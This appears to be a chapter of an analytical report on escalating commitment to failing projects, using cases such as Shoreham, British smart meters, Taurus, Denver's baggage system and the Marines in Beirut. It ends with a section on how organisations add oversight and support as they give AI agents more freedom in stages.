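The estimated cost of the Shoreham nuclear power plant in New York rose from about $70 million to $5.6 billion, even though the Long Island Lighting Company was not bidding against a rival when it decided to build the plant. The plant never went into commercial service. Great Britain's smart meter rollout has also cost more and taken longer than planned, but millions of homes use the meters.

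### A nuclear plant that never opened

LILCO announced the Shoreham plant in April 1965, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996). Ross and Staw's *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993) dates the announcement to 1966. The table uses the Comptroller's figures, except for the 1976 and 1977 estimates, which come from the magazine *RAIN* (1977). The last column is the cost divided by the plant's size.

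| Estimate made in | Size (megawatts) | Cost | Expected completion | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | – | $65–75 million | – | – |
| 1967 | 540 | $124 million | 1973 | $230 |
| 1969 | 820 | $217 million | 1975 | $265 |
| 1973 | 820 | $560 million | 1977 | $680 |
| 1976 | 820 | $969 million | 1979 | $1,180 |
| 1977 | 820 | $1.16 billion | 1980 | $1,420 |
| Final cost | 820 | $5.6 billion | – | $6,830 |

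LILCO blamed most of the increase on federal safety rules that became stricter during construction. Stricter rules raised costs at other plants too. The National Regulatory Research Institute's *Construction Cost Overruns in Electric Utilities* (1980) found that more than two-thirds of the nuclear plants it reviewed had cost over twice their first estimates. Unexpected inflation and interest accounted for little more than a third of a typical overrun at the time, and the rest came directly or indirectly from changing safety requirements. Some of that money paid for better protection, for example against earthquakes, and some paid for fitting new systems into plants that were already designed and partly built.

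In December 1985 New York's utility regulator ruled that errors by LILCO's managers had caused $1.4 billion of Shoreham's cost, a quarter of the total, and that shareholders would have to bear it. The National Regulatory Research Institute had estimated that better management might have saved 4–8% of the cost of some plants, so Shoreham was an unusually bad case if the regulator was right. Another $2 billion of the total was interest, which grew with every delay.

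After a reactor overheated at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, required evacuation plans for the areas around nuclear plants. Suffolk County, where the Shoreham plant stood, withdrew from LILCO's evacuation planning in 1983. LILCO finished major construction that year, but the plant's backup diesel generators failed in a test.

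In 1985 the commission allowed LILCO to test the reactor at up to 5% of its capacity. Even a low-power test makes the fuel and parts of the plant radioactive. LILCO went ahead in August because its managers thought a full licence was probable and that more delay would only add to the cost.

Public opposition grew after a hurricane cut power across Long Island that September and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl the following April. In July 1986 the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, with the power to buy LILCO and close Shoreham. The authority made three offers for the company in 1988, rising from $8.75 to $12 a share, and LILCO's board rejected them all. In 1989 LILCO agreed never to run the plant, and in return the state agreed to restore the company's finances, partly through higher electricity prices. The closure, dismantling and property costs came to about $965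 million.

### Which decisions at Shoreham were escalation

Between 1967 and 1969, LILCO increased the plant's size by about half, citing economies of scale and growing demand. The cost per kilowatt rose by only 15%. The larger reactor added capability, so it was not a supporting commitment, and there had not yet been any bad news about the project.

By 1973 the cost estimate had more than doubled with no change in the plant's planned size, which showed that the 1969 forecast had been poor. But construction was only starting, so LILCO could still compare a $560 million plant with other sources of power almost as if it were choosing for the first time. It expected demand to keep growing, and the Comptroller's account does not show that cancelling would have been better.

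During construction, safety changes and interest charges followed from the decision to build, so the cost growth was escalation in the broad sense. Bad news also came almost every year. It is harder to say whether LILCO should have stopped. Without interest, the plant cost $3.6 billion. Even if LILCO had already spent all of its 1977 estimate of $1.16 billion, at least $2.4 billion of work remained, or almost $3,000 per kilowatt. In 1980 the National Regulatory Research Institute thought that an entire new nuclear plant might cost about $1,400 per kilowatt, in 1979 prices, if safety rules kept changing. If LILCO had known in 1977 what the plant would cost, it would probably have stopped then.

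Much of this was forecasting error on LILCO's part, but that excuse gets weaker with each revision of the cost estimate. By 1977 the estimate had risen more than fivefold in eight years, and anyone who took the latest figure at face value was ignoring that record. As with the quarry's conveyor, managers should have allowed for costs that were not yet in the estimate.

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992), which uses a nuclear plant as its example, separates two kinds of uncertainty. A company resolves technical uncertainty, such as how much work a design needs, only by doing the work. Uncertainty about the price and quantity of labour and materials comes from outside the project. Future safety rules belong mostly to the second kind, because regulators would have changed them whether or not LILCO kept building. Building more of the plant would therefore not have shown LILCO how much those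 rules would cost. LILCO could have learned about them by waiting, although waiting with a half-built plant was expensive.

The county's withdrawal in 1983 threatened the plant's benefits, because the plant was worth almost nothing without a licence. By then, however, LILCO had spent most of the money, and a nearly complete plant with a fair chance of opening was worth some more effort. In 1985, *The Christian Science Monitor*'s *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry* reported an estimate from a group that favoured alternatives such as conservation and imported power. The group estimated that these would cost about as much as Shoreham. If that meant the plant's full cost, even an opponent's figures favoured finishing it, since most of that cost was sunk.

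The 1985 test is a stronger candidate for escalation in the strict sense, because it created a new exit cost. Dismantling the plant later cost $181.5 million and disposing of the contaminated fuel cost $115 million, or about $297 million together. LILCO could have avoided most of that by abandoning a reactor it had never switched on. Suppose the chance of opening was p, and testing early was worth D million dollars if the plant did open. The test was worthwhile only if

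pD > 297(1 − p)

If the chance of opening was 80%, the time saved had to be worth more than $74 million. At 50% it had to be worth more than $297 million, and at 20% nearly $1.2 billion. LILCO's managers considered a licence probable, and the commission did approve the evacuation plan without the county and grant a full licence in April 1989. But the plant also needed the state government to let it run. Managers who gave enough weight to the county's opposition should have postponed the test. We can't be sure that LILCO's managers escalated in the strict sense, because we have no record of the odds they had in mind.

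Holding out from 1986 to 1989 may have been sensible bargaining for the company, because the authority raised its offer twice and the final settlement rescued the company's finances. But as with Expo 86, a choice that made sense for the decision makers could be bad for the people who paid. Customers paid much of the cost, and in 1994 Shoreham added an average of $424 to each household's electricity bills.

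The risk of an accident and the difficulty of evacuating Long Island were better reasons to close Shoreham than avoiding price rises, because closure could reduce those problems. In the law that created the authority, legislators argued that customers would face further price rises to pay for construction if the plant opened. But customers paid for most of the construction anyway, and at the end of 1994 they still owed $3.5 billion for a plant that was no longer a power station.

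Ross and Staw's study of Shoreham supported a model in which the forces behind escalation change over time. The sequence of events is consistent with that model. Early on, the plant's expected benefits were enough to explain why LILCO continued, but by the end the company was also negotiating over who would pay for its exit.

### Smart meters in Great Britain

A smart meter records a home's gas or electricity use and sends the readings to the supplier. Britain's energy companies install the meters under a government-led programme, which needed a national data network so that meters would keep working when households changed supplier. Many first-generation meters used the original supplier's own system instead and could lose their smart functions after a switch. Engineers have had to enrol these meters on the national network or replace them. Many meters also send data over older mobile networks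 that operators plan to close by 2033, so these meters will need new communications units.

The UK's smart meter rollout was originally due to finish by 2019 (Current News, *UK falling behind on smart meter installation*). By March 2023, 57% of meters were smart, but about 3 million of those, or 9%, were not working as intended (City A.M., *Three million smart meters not working as intended as government rollout stalls*). Only about 52% of all meters were therefore smart and working as intended.

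The table puts the report's three questions to each part of the programme.

| Stage | Did earlier commitments cause it? | Had bad news arrived? | Was stopping better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the national network | Yes, as planned | No | No sign of it |
| Enrolling or replacing first-generation meters | Yes | Yes | Probably not, where enrolment was cheap |
| Replacing communications units | Yes | Yes | Depends on each meter's remaining life |
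| Fitting the remaining 43% | Partly | Yes | Unclear without new forecasts |

Planners had foreseen the need for the network. Enrolling a meter that is already installed can be good value even if installing it was a mistake. Any decision to keep fitting first-generation meters after the fault was known is more questionable, because each new meter added to the later repair work. Suppliers should have compared the cost of that work with the cost of waiting for a better meter. If waiting was cheaper, continuing was escalation in the strict sense.

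Planners could have foreseen at least part of the mobile problem, because meters stay in use for many years and mobile technology changes quickly. Whether to replace the communications unit now has to be decided for each meter. If, for example, a new unit costs £60 to fit and a working smart meter saves £10 a year more than an ordinary one, replacing the unit saves money if the meter will last more than another six years.

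The government estimated the total cost of the smart meter rollout at £13.5 billion, based on a 2019 analysis. Fix Radio's *Smart meter rollout remains years behind schedule warns National Audit Office* reports that installations were costing more than expected, partly because engineers were scarce. Nichols's *Smart meter delay means promised green gains lower than expected* reports that an earlier audit found the delay had cut the expected net benefit by more than £2 billion.

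The figures in the City A.M. report imply about 58 million meters in all, so the estimate is roughly £230 per meter. That average is a poor guide to whether the programme should continue. The money already spent on the network is sunk, which reduces the cost of each further meter below the average, but suppliers have already reached most of the customers who wanted a meter, and persuading the rest will cost more.

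The National Audit Office's *Update on the rollout of smart meters* (2023) asked for more openness about overall costs and benefits, and noted that the government and suppliers disagreed about the reasons for the delay. The missed dates and higher installation costs are clearly forecasting errors. They do not establish escalation in the strict sense, because finishing late can still be better than stopping. But a government that relies on an old forecast for years cannot tell whether it is escalating its commitment.

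### How often costs overrun

Shoreham and the smart meters are well known partly because they went badly. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, and his colleagues have collected cost data on thousands of other projects. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) uses their database to compare project types by cost overrun, meaning the inflation-adjusted increase over budget.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | On or under budget | More than 50% over |
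|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| Information technology | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Road | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Energy transmission | 54 | 5% | 63% | 4% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

Shoreham cost ten times its 1973 estimate, but that figure includes inflation and interest. US consumer prices were about 2.2 times as high in 1983 as in 1973. Adjusting for inflation and leaving out the $2 billion of interest reduces the overrun to very roughly 190%, still well above the nuclear average.

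Information technology projects overran their budgets by 73% on average, but most stayed within budget. At most 23% overran by 50% or less, so the 18% with larger overruns must have averaged at least 340% to produce that mean. A manager who plans for a 73% overrun will therefore usually set aside too much money, but occasionally far too little.

*What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports a worse figure, with nine in ten megaprojects overrunning. Size may explain part of the difference, since most road and software projects are not megaprojects. Place and sample also matter. In *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the average overrun was only 16.5%, and 32% of projects came in up to 20% under budget. Individual projects ranged from 40% under budget to 164% over.

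These are base rates for bad forecasts, and they say little about how often managers should have stopped.

### Commitment before the official decision

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured against. Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*, argue that governments often commit to a project well before they formally approve it. They use "lock-in" to mean over-commitment to an inefficient project before approval, or to inefficient specifications after it.

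Cantarelli and colleagues studied two Dutch railways, the Betuweroute freight line from Rotterdam towards Germany and the HSL-South high-speed line towards Belgium. They date the real decisions to 1992, when the cabinet began a planning procedure that made withdrawal very difficult, although Parliament did not approve the lines until 1996.

| Railway | Final cost | Overrun from 1996 estimate | Overrun from 1992 estimate |
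|---|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | €4.66 billion | 12.7% | 64.6% |
| HSL-South | €7.17 billion | 110% | 404% |

These percentages imply that the estimate for the Betuweroute rose by 46% between 1992 and 1996, and the one for HSL-South by 140%. The usual measure of overrun leaves out those increases because they came before parliament voted.

The Betuweroute offers some evidence of escalation in the strict sense. The government's economic policy bureau found that existing rail capacity was higher than expected, so the country could have built the new line in phases. Politicians did not take that finding into account, and they never fully considered carrying more freight by river and canal. They had also assumed that private investors would help pay. By the time that proved impossible, the project was too far along to abandon.

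Ministers had agreed internationally that trains on HSL-South, a Dutch high-speed rail line, would run at 300 kilometres an hour, and the Dutch cabinet then kept to that speed. Cantarelli and colleagues report that none of the arguments for this speed proved accurate. The government did replace an unpopular first plan and add a stop at Antwerp.

The study gives stronger evidence that commitment came early than that early commitment caused the overruns. The researchers looked for signs of lock-in such as sunk costs, inflexibility and a need to justify earlier choices. Successful projects could show the same signs, and the study included none for comparison. Another sign, escalating commitment, is also part of what the researchers mean by lock-in, so finding it does little to explain why commitment escalated. They also did not calculate whether the Netherlands would have been better off stopping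 either line in 1992 or 1996.

For a staged deployment, the useful information is when each review took place and when commitments were made. An official review has little value if contracts, agreements or public promises have already settled the decision.

### Software projects that auditors would have stopped

In *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) tried to measure escalation. They sent surveys to 2,231 American information systems auditors, and 579 replied. They defined escalation as continuing to give resources to a troubled project that the auditor thought managers should have stopped or redirected.

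The frequency estimates came from 361 auditors with at least three years' experience who had worked with at least five projects. On average, they said that 38% of their last five projects and 30% of all the projects in their careers had escalated. They guessed that the share across the industry was 38%. Escalation lasted 21 months on average, and half of the escalated projects continued for at least 15 months after the auditor would have acted.

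The 30–40% rate probably overstates escalation in the strict sense. The definition includes projects that needed a new direction, which managers may have been right to continue in some form. It also relies on the auditor's judgement, often in hindsight. Of the 243 escalated projects with a recorded outcome, 23% were completed successfully. The auditors may have been wrong to want a change in some of these, although a project can also succeed when continuing it unchanged was a poor decision.

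For comparison, the researchers asked for completed projects that had run so smoothly that the auditor never thought of stopping them. Of the 91 projects in this group that had not escalated, 84% were complete and successful. Those that went over budget did so by an average of 18%, against 156% for escalated projects. Projects chosen this way would have done better whatever managers of troubled projects decided, so the comparison may make escalation look more harmful than it was. Measuring the harm done by continuing would require data on troubled projects that managers stopped at a similar point.

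Keil and colleagues also tested which explanations best separated the two groups. The odds of escalation were 21 times higher where managers argued that they had come too far to quit or were nearly finished, and about four times higher where they cited past spending. This agrees with the experiments in which nearness to completion explained part of an apparent sunk cost effect. However, people rarely argue that they have come too far to quit unless someone has suggested quitting, which is unlikely on a smooth project. The difference between the groups may therefore partly reflect how often managers had to defend their projects.

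### Successful networks also needed growing support

Critics can reasonably object that nearly every successful technology has needed more support as it spread. For example, in *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes described how electricity systems grew between 1880 and 1930. One component would fall behind the others and hold back the whole system, so engineers and investors would concentrate on it. Hughes called this component a "reverse salient", after the military term for a section of a front line that lags behind an advance.

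Early power stations supplied low-voltage direct current, which needed so much copper that they could serve only nearby customers. Transmission was the lagging component. The physics explains why investment in it paid so well. Sending power P at voltage V requires a current of P/V, and a wire of resistance R then wastes

P²R/V²

Raising the voltage tenfold allows a wire with a hundred times the resistance, and so a hundredth of the copper, for the same loss. Alternating current made this practical because transformers could raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again for customers. One station could then serve many towns, which made larger generators worthwhile. These generators needed more lines and customers.

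Spending commitments grew for fifty years, each created by the one before, but these investments made it cheaper to supply the next customer. By contrast, each addition to the fuel trucks that burn their own load brings less benefit, until there is none. Managers can look for this difference by tracking the cost per unit of service. At Shoreham, the estimated cost per kilowatt rose at every revision, while the plant's size stayed the same after 1969.

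The cost of expanding supporting infrastructure can also become fairly predictable. According to the National Regulatory Research Institute, most American transmission and distribution costs rose no faster than general construction costs in the 1970s. That is consistent with the average overrun of 5% for energy transmission in the Oxford data, although that average is based on only 54 projects.

Studying only failures can make unplanned support look like a stronger warning sign than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts succeed and 40 fail, and 45 of the successes and 36 of the failures need unplanned support. A researcher who looked only at the failures would find that 90% needed it, and might take it for a strong warning sign. But 75% of the successes needed it too. Of the 81 rollouts that needed unplanned support, 36 failed, or about 44%, compared with 40% of all rollouts.

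Hughes's history has the opposite weakness, because it follows systems that grew. Investors must also have put money into lagging components that never caught up, and those ventures left less for historians to study. A fair test would select rollouts at their start and follow all of them, including those stopped early.

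## What stops a commitment from growing

Before anything goes wrong, a company can prepare to stop a project by capping the budget, having somebody else review the project, checking its forecasts against similar projects, or keeping an alternative ready. Experiments support some of these remedies, but none is reliable by itself.

### Spending limits and active choices

If the quarry guard's contract expires every January, the company has to decide each year whether it still wants him, because he stays only if somebody signs a new one. A contract with the same wages that renews itself every January would keep him there until somebody cancelled it.

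In a 1979 experiment, Joel Brockner, Myril Shaw and Jeffrey Rubin found that people trying to win a prize invested less when they had to choose actively to continue. They also tended to invest less when they set a limit beforehand. In *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps* (1980), Rubin, Brockner and colleagues had participants pay for each tick of a counter in the hope of winning a cash award. Participants could quit at any time, but they went on paying if they did nothing.

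Wages, rent and maintenance build up in the same way, so a limit should cover support as well as the capability. Suppose the quarry's directors approve $550,000 for the crusher and its power line, and require a new vote before the total exceeds $600,000. The site manager can buy the $30,000 fence without a vote. The guard's first year of wages would then bring the total to $640,000, so the directors would have to vote on the guard and could reconsider whether the pit was worth guarding.

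Limits fail when the people who set them can ignore them. In Hafenbrädl and Woike's auctions, asking bidders to set themselves a non-binding limit did not reduce overbidding. A manager can also evade a limit by moving costs into another budget, for example by paying other workers overtime to watch the crusher. And if directors have to approve forty renewals a month, they will probably sign most of them without reading them.

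### Rules and reviewers from outside the project

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) asked senior executives to make decisions about failing new products, and tested five ways to make them more willing to stop. Giving executives better information made little difference, as did having them commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own. Having them commit to a predetermined rule worked much better, and so did bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop. Bringing in a new person worked slightly better than the predetermined rule, but neither completely removed the bias toward continuing.

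A predetermined rule may have done better than rules executives wrote for themselves because executives wrote lenient rules or found it easier to excuse breaking their own. In these experiments, the researchers could decide which products were failing. In a real company, a rule's usefulness depends on how well it defines failure, and a new decision maker has to find out how the product is doing.

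The London Stock Exchange's Taurus project got a new decision maker, but he took more than three years to stop it. *Cutting Your Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the project, which was meant to replace paper share transfers with electronic ones. Peter Rawlins inherited it when he became chief executive in November 1989. By his own account, he doubted it from the start, but people kept telling him to leave it alone, and he had many other reforms to make.

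The London Stock Exchange had expected to spend about £1 million adapting a software package for Taurus, its planned share settlement system. By the middle of 1992 it had spent £14 million and adapted only half the package. That autumn Peter Rawlins, the exchange's chief executive, refused to pay for 18 more consultants and commissioned a review from Andersen Consulting, which reported in December that the design was still unfinished and the system needed another three years. The exchange cancelled Taurus in March 1993. It had spent over £80 million, and financial firms had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for the system.

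Coopers & Lybrand had judged the project feasible in an earlier outside review, in August 1991. But a Coopers partner was already overseeing Taurus, so the firm was partly judging its own work. Rawlins still needed Coopers to confirm Andersen's findings in 1993, because he expected his board to dismiss them otherwise. He also offered to take the blame, and resigned on the day the exchange announced the cancellation. Much of this account comes from Rawlins, who had reason to present his exit as planned. Even so, he plainly had less to defend than the people who had started Taurus, but for three years that was not enough to stop the project.

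### Forecasts from similar projects

A reviewer also needs a forecast that doesn't come from the project's own plan. One method is to find how far similar finished projects exceeded their budgets and raise the new estimate by that amount. By the Oxford figures, adding 50% to the budget would have covered the cost of 82% of the information technology projects and 91% of the roads, but only 45% of the nuclear plants.

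We can run a rough test on the two Dutch railways by adding 34%, the average rail overrun in the Oxford data, to their 1996 estimates, which we can work out from the final costs and overruns.

| Railway | 1996 estimate | Estimate plus 34% | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | €4.1 billion | €5.5 billion | €4.7 billion |
| HSL-South | €3.4 billion | €4.6 billion | €7.2 billion |
| Both | €7.5 billion | €10.1 billion | €11.8 billion |

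The correction makes the Betuweroute forecast worse and the HSL-South forecast better. For the two together, it cuts the shortfall from 36% to about 14%. Two railways are too few to prove much. Planners in 1996 also didn't have the Oxford data, which may include these lines. A proper test would calculate the correction from older projects and apply it to many later ones.

The method can also fail if the planner chooses the wrong comparison. An automated baggage system, for example, could be classed as software, as machinery, or as something nobody has built at that size before. The starting point for measuring overruns matters too, because overruns measured from formal approval are little help in correcting an estimate made years earlier.

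### Cheaper ways out

Exit costs reduce the value of deciding in stages, so it can be worth paying to keep them low. Suppose the quarry could rent its crusher for $130,000 a year instead of buying it for $400,000. If the pit closes after a year, the company could resell a purchased crusher for $150,000, so buying would cost $250,000 and renting would save $120,000. If the pit lasts five years and the crusher is then worthless, renting would cost $250,000 more. If those are the only two possibilities, renting costs less on average when the chance of closing after a year is above about 68%.

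That is a high chance, so a short contract isn't necessarily prudent. The owner of the crusher could also raise the rent at renewal. Equipment that the company can use elsewhere may be a better choice. The company can move a crusher on wheels to the next pit, but it has to find a buyer for one bolted to the floor.

A working fallback also makes a commitment easier to abandon, because the service can continue. Rawlins could tell his board that Talisman, the exchange's existing system, was old but worked. However, a fallback needs its own upkeep and staff, so it can become another supporting commitment.

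### Denver's automated baggage system

Denver began building a new airport in 1989. The city first planned to move bags with ordinary tugs and carts, according to *Denver International Airport* (1995), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. In 1992 the city hired BAE Automated Systems to build an automated baggage system for the whole airport, although there was a risk that the system would not be ready for the scheduled opening in October 1993.

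GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994) describes a $193 million network with 17 miles of track and 4,000 small carts, meant to bring bags to aircraft within 20 minutes. In tests, the sensors failed to detect piles of jammed bags. After a jam, the software lost track of which carts were full and loaded more bags into them. Westword's *Crash and Carry*, a local newspaper report published before the airport opened, points out that the airport had no backup.

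In April 1994, Denver invited reporters to watch a test of the automated baggage system at its new airport. They saw clothes and other belongings scattered under the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the airport's opening indefinitely, but at first he still insisted that it would wait for the automated system. By early August he had ordered a conventional one.

*De-Escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) divides the reversal of a commitment into four phases: recognising the problem, re-examining the earlier choice, looking for an alternative and carrying out an exit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Webb re-examined his choice because of the cost of delay, and an outside consultant's report made tugs and carts a respectable option again. City officials blamed BAE for the failure and called the conventional system a temporary backup, which let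 them avoid saying that the original decision was wrong.

The change made financial sense. GAO put the cost of delay to the end of February 1995 at about $360 million. Excluding the $86 million for changes to the baggage systems, delay cost roughly $20 million a month. The conventional system cost about $51 million, so it paid for itself if it opened the airport two and a half months sooner. FlightGlobal, a trade publication, gave a higher figure of $33 million a month, but GAO's estimate allows for what the old airport was still earning.

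By the same arithmetic, a $51 million fallback would have been worth building at the start if the chance of such a delay was above about one in five. That assumes the fallback would have prevented the whole delay, which is generous because construction was also late. *The Baggage System at Denver* recommends installing a backup from the start, but staffing one would have been expensive. United Airlines expected to need 600 more baggage workers with the conventional system.

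United had planned its operations around automation and resisted the change. In September 1994 the city agreed to spend about $35 million on modifications, and United took over the contract for a simpler automated system on its own concourse. Part of the $35 million was an exit cost, since it bought United's consent. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late. The reversal reduced the city's dependence on automation but not its spending, and the total cost of handling baggage rose from $195 million to more than $290 million.

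The remaining automated system was eventually abandoned too. Calleam Consulting's *Denver Airport Baggage Handling System Case Study* (2008) puts its maintenance cost at $1 million a month, more than running tugs and carts would have cost.

### The Marines at Beirut airport

American Marines went to Beirut in September 1982 as part of a multinational force with French, Italian and later British troops. The Lebanese government had asked for help restoring its authority after the massacres at the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. *The Making of a Tragedy* (2023), a history of the intervention, argues that the mission's aims were never clear, and that the Marines were supposed to be neutral while the United States armed and trained one side. By the autumn of 1983, American warships were firing at targets that threatened the Lebanese army.

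On 23 October 1983 a suicide bomber destroyed the Marines' barracks at the airport and killed 241 American servicemen. President Reagan said the next day that keeping the Marines in Lebanon was vital to peace, the news agency JTA reported in *Reagan Continued U.S. Presence in Lebanon Is Vital to Mideast Stability*. Congress pressed him to withdraw them. He resisted for more than three months because he feared that leaving would be "the end of Lebanon", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Ronald Reagan Administration* (1984).

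The Lebanese army lost West Beirut in early February 1984, and some of its soldiers deserted or refused to fight. The US Marines were there to help a government that no longer controlled the area around them. The administration admitted in its report to Congress that the Marines had "become a target" (Reagan Library, *Lebanon Report*, 1984). On 7 February Reagan announced that they would move to ships offshore.

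In the same statement, he also widened the navy's authority to fire (Reagan Library, 1984), so one commitment grew on the day another began to shrink. The next day two warships fired 790 rounds at positions in Syrian-controlled territory. Protection was already the larger expense. *Letter to the Speaker of the House and the President Pro Tempore* (Reagan, 1984) lists the year's costs as $14.6 million for the Marines' deployment and $44.9 million for naval support. If the deployment is the capability, the support multiplier was about 4, although the ships did more than guard Marines.

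Allies made leaving easier for the United States. Britain had told Washington that it would move its troops to ships within a day, and Reagan told Margaret Thatcher in a declassified White House letter (1984) that he had announced the American move partly to get ahead of a leak. JTA's *State Dept. Says Reagan's Order to Move Marines out of Beirut* (1984) reported that the State Department insisted this was not a pullout. At the end of March, Reagan ended American participation in the force. He said the goals had not changed but the force was no longer a necessary or appropriate way to reach them. About 100 Marines stayed to guard the embassy.

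It is hard to say whether Reagan should have withdrawn the Marines in October. The case for staying, which the administration was still making in February, was that Syria might negotiate if it believed the force would remain. This argument had some merit, since Syria did put more pressure on Lebanon's president once the Marines had left. But the force could achieve little unless the Lebanese army could hold the capital. After West Beirut fell, keeping the Marines at the airport would have been escalation in the strict sense, because an offshore force could still support the government at much less risk.

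### What changed before each reversal

| | Denver | Beirut |
|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | The same mayor | The same president |
| Public failure | The April 1994 test | The October 1983 bombing, then the loss of West Beirut |
| Available alternative | Tugs, carts and conveyors | Ships offshore |
| Aim | Open the airport, automated or not | Support Lebanon without Marines at the airport |
| Time from first public failure to reversal | Three to four months | About three and a half months |

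Both leaders reversed course without being replaced, although bringing in a new decision maker was the best remedy in Boulding and colleagues' experiments. Both faced a public failure and had an alternative. Public failure alone was not enough, because both leaders at first repeated their commitment, and LILCO carried on at Shoreham for six years after a failed test.

Webb and Reagan also described the change as serving an older, broader goal. Denver had wanted an airport before it wanted automated baggage handling, whereas the quarry invented its apprenticeship scheme after a bad survey. A reviewer can check whether the goal was on record before the bad news arrived. But Webb's and Reagan's cases both ended in reversal, so they can't show how often the same conditions fail to produce one.

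### The case against stopping early

Helga Drummond, the management scholar who wrote the main history of Taurus, has also argued that it is sometimes right to persist. People can quit too soon as well as too late, but quitting too soon is harder to study because an abandoned project leaves no record of what it would have earned.

A strict rule might have stopped Denver's airport from opening. The airport cost three times its original budget, according to *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational* (Zulkey, 2023). That comparison is harsh, since GAO attributed most of a $1 billion rise in construction costs to changes in the airport's scope, but many budget rules would have required its cancellation. Yet in late 1994, with most of the money spent, GAO expected the airport to cover its costs once it opened. Lasting shortfalls would have become likely only if traffic fell 20–25%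 below forecast.

On a smaller scale, finishing the quarry's conveyor was still the right choice after its expected cost had more than doubled. A stop rule based on total overrun will cancel projects like this when they are nearly complete, which a rule based on remaining costs and benefits avoids if the forecasts are sound.

Any rule will make some mistakes, and whether it is worth having depends on how many. Suppose a share b of projects should stop. The rule catches a share h of those, saving L each time, but also stops a share f of the good projects, losing G each time. It pays if

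bhL > (1 − b)fG

Suppose 30% of projects should be stopped, and a stopping rule catches 80% of them, saving $100,000 on each. The rule also stops 20% of the good projects, which would each have earned $150,000. Averaged over all projects, it saves $24,000 and loses $21,000 per project, a net gain of $3,000. If the good projects would each have earned $200,000, the average loss is $28,000 and the company is better off without the rule.

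A rule that followed the auditors' judgement in Keil and colleagues' survey would have stopped or redirected about 56 projects that later finished successfully. Some of these projects may have cost more than they were worth, so the number worth finishing could be lower.

A company can reduce these losses if its rule triggers a review instead of an automatic stop, but this restores some of the discretion the rule was meant to limit. An automatic stop makes more sense when the next step would be dangerous or would create a large new exit cost, as the low-power test did at Shoreham. When a pause is cheap and the project may have other uses, a review by someone outside it is usually better.

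### What the first approval should record

A later reviewer can apply the three questions only if someone recorded the necessary information at the start. The quarry's approval might have looked like this.

| Question for the reviewer | What to record | Quarry example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the new commitment arise from the earlier one? | The support expected, with its cost, and what the site would need anyway | A $150,000 power line; no guard, with or without the crusher |
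| Had bad news arrived? | A measure, the level that counts as failure, a date, and who reports it | A hardness survey in the second spring, which the surveyor sends straight to the directors |
| Was stopping better? | Forecast benefits and remaining costs, resale value, exit costs and the best alternative | Yearly earnings and running costs; $150,000 from a dealer; a $25,000 penalty for giving up the power line early |

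The forecasts should give ranges with probabilities and list the past projects they are based on. If the directors had put the chance of theft at 5%, a reviewer could later see that they hadn't expected to need a guard and ask what other costs they had missed. The record should also specify whose costs and benefits count. Otherwise a manager's reputation can influence the calculation, as the premier's did with Expo 86.

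It has to exist before the real commitment, which may come well before the official vote, as it did with the Dutch railways. Managers will need to revise the forecasts, but they should add new, dated figures and keep the old ones. The approval should also name someone who can close the whole pit, and require that every request for support above the limit go to that person. When the guard's contract comes up for renewal, that person would receive the request with the survey attached.

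## Organisations that adopt AI agents in stages

An organisation often starts with an AI agent that drafts work for a person to check, and gives it more freedom later. Suppose the quarry company's first agent drafts orders for spare parts, which a clerk sends. Next, the agent sends each order itself once the clerk has approved it. Later, it sends any order below $500 without approval. Eventually the company has thirty agents, which also handle invoices and maintenance schedules.

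### What each step adds

| Step | New access | New support |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts orders | Stock records and price lists | Accurate records; a clerk who checks every draft |
| Sends orders after approval | The supplier's ordering system | The agent's own login; a log of its actions; an approval screen |
| Sends small orders alone | A spending limit | An isolated copy of the system for testing; alerts; a way to cancel orders; someone on call |
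| Many agents | Each other's output | A list of agents and who answers for each; shared rules for exchanging data; spot checks; incident reports |

Some of this support is new technology. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed systems outside the agents themselves, which they compare to traffic lights rather than driving lessons. "Identity binding" links an agent's actions to a person or company. "Oversight layers" let someone step in before or while an agent acts, and "rollbacks" undo what it has done. Chan and colleagues leave out the computing power and memory that agents need to run, so an adopter has to pay for more than the systems they list.

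A company can build and use some of these systems alone, such as an approval screen, but an identity for the agent is of little use until suppliers recognise it. Companies may also choose incompatible ways for agents to communicate. An early adopter could then have to replace working equipment, as happened with Britain's first smart meters.

Even an agent that only drafts needs support. In MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), officials at the US Defense Logistics Agency said they were settling on a single authoritative source for supply data and standardising practices that differed across the agency. Only part of this work is a supporting commitment, because better records would help the agency even without AI.

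Access rights become harder to set as an agent reads more. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a sales executive at Broadcom, which sells security software, gave the example of a system that can read maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans. No single document shows which units are least ready to fight, but the system could work it out from them together. He has a commercial interest in raising the problem, but it is real, because permissions normally apply to documents and not to conclusions drawn from them.

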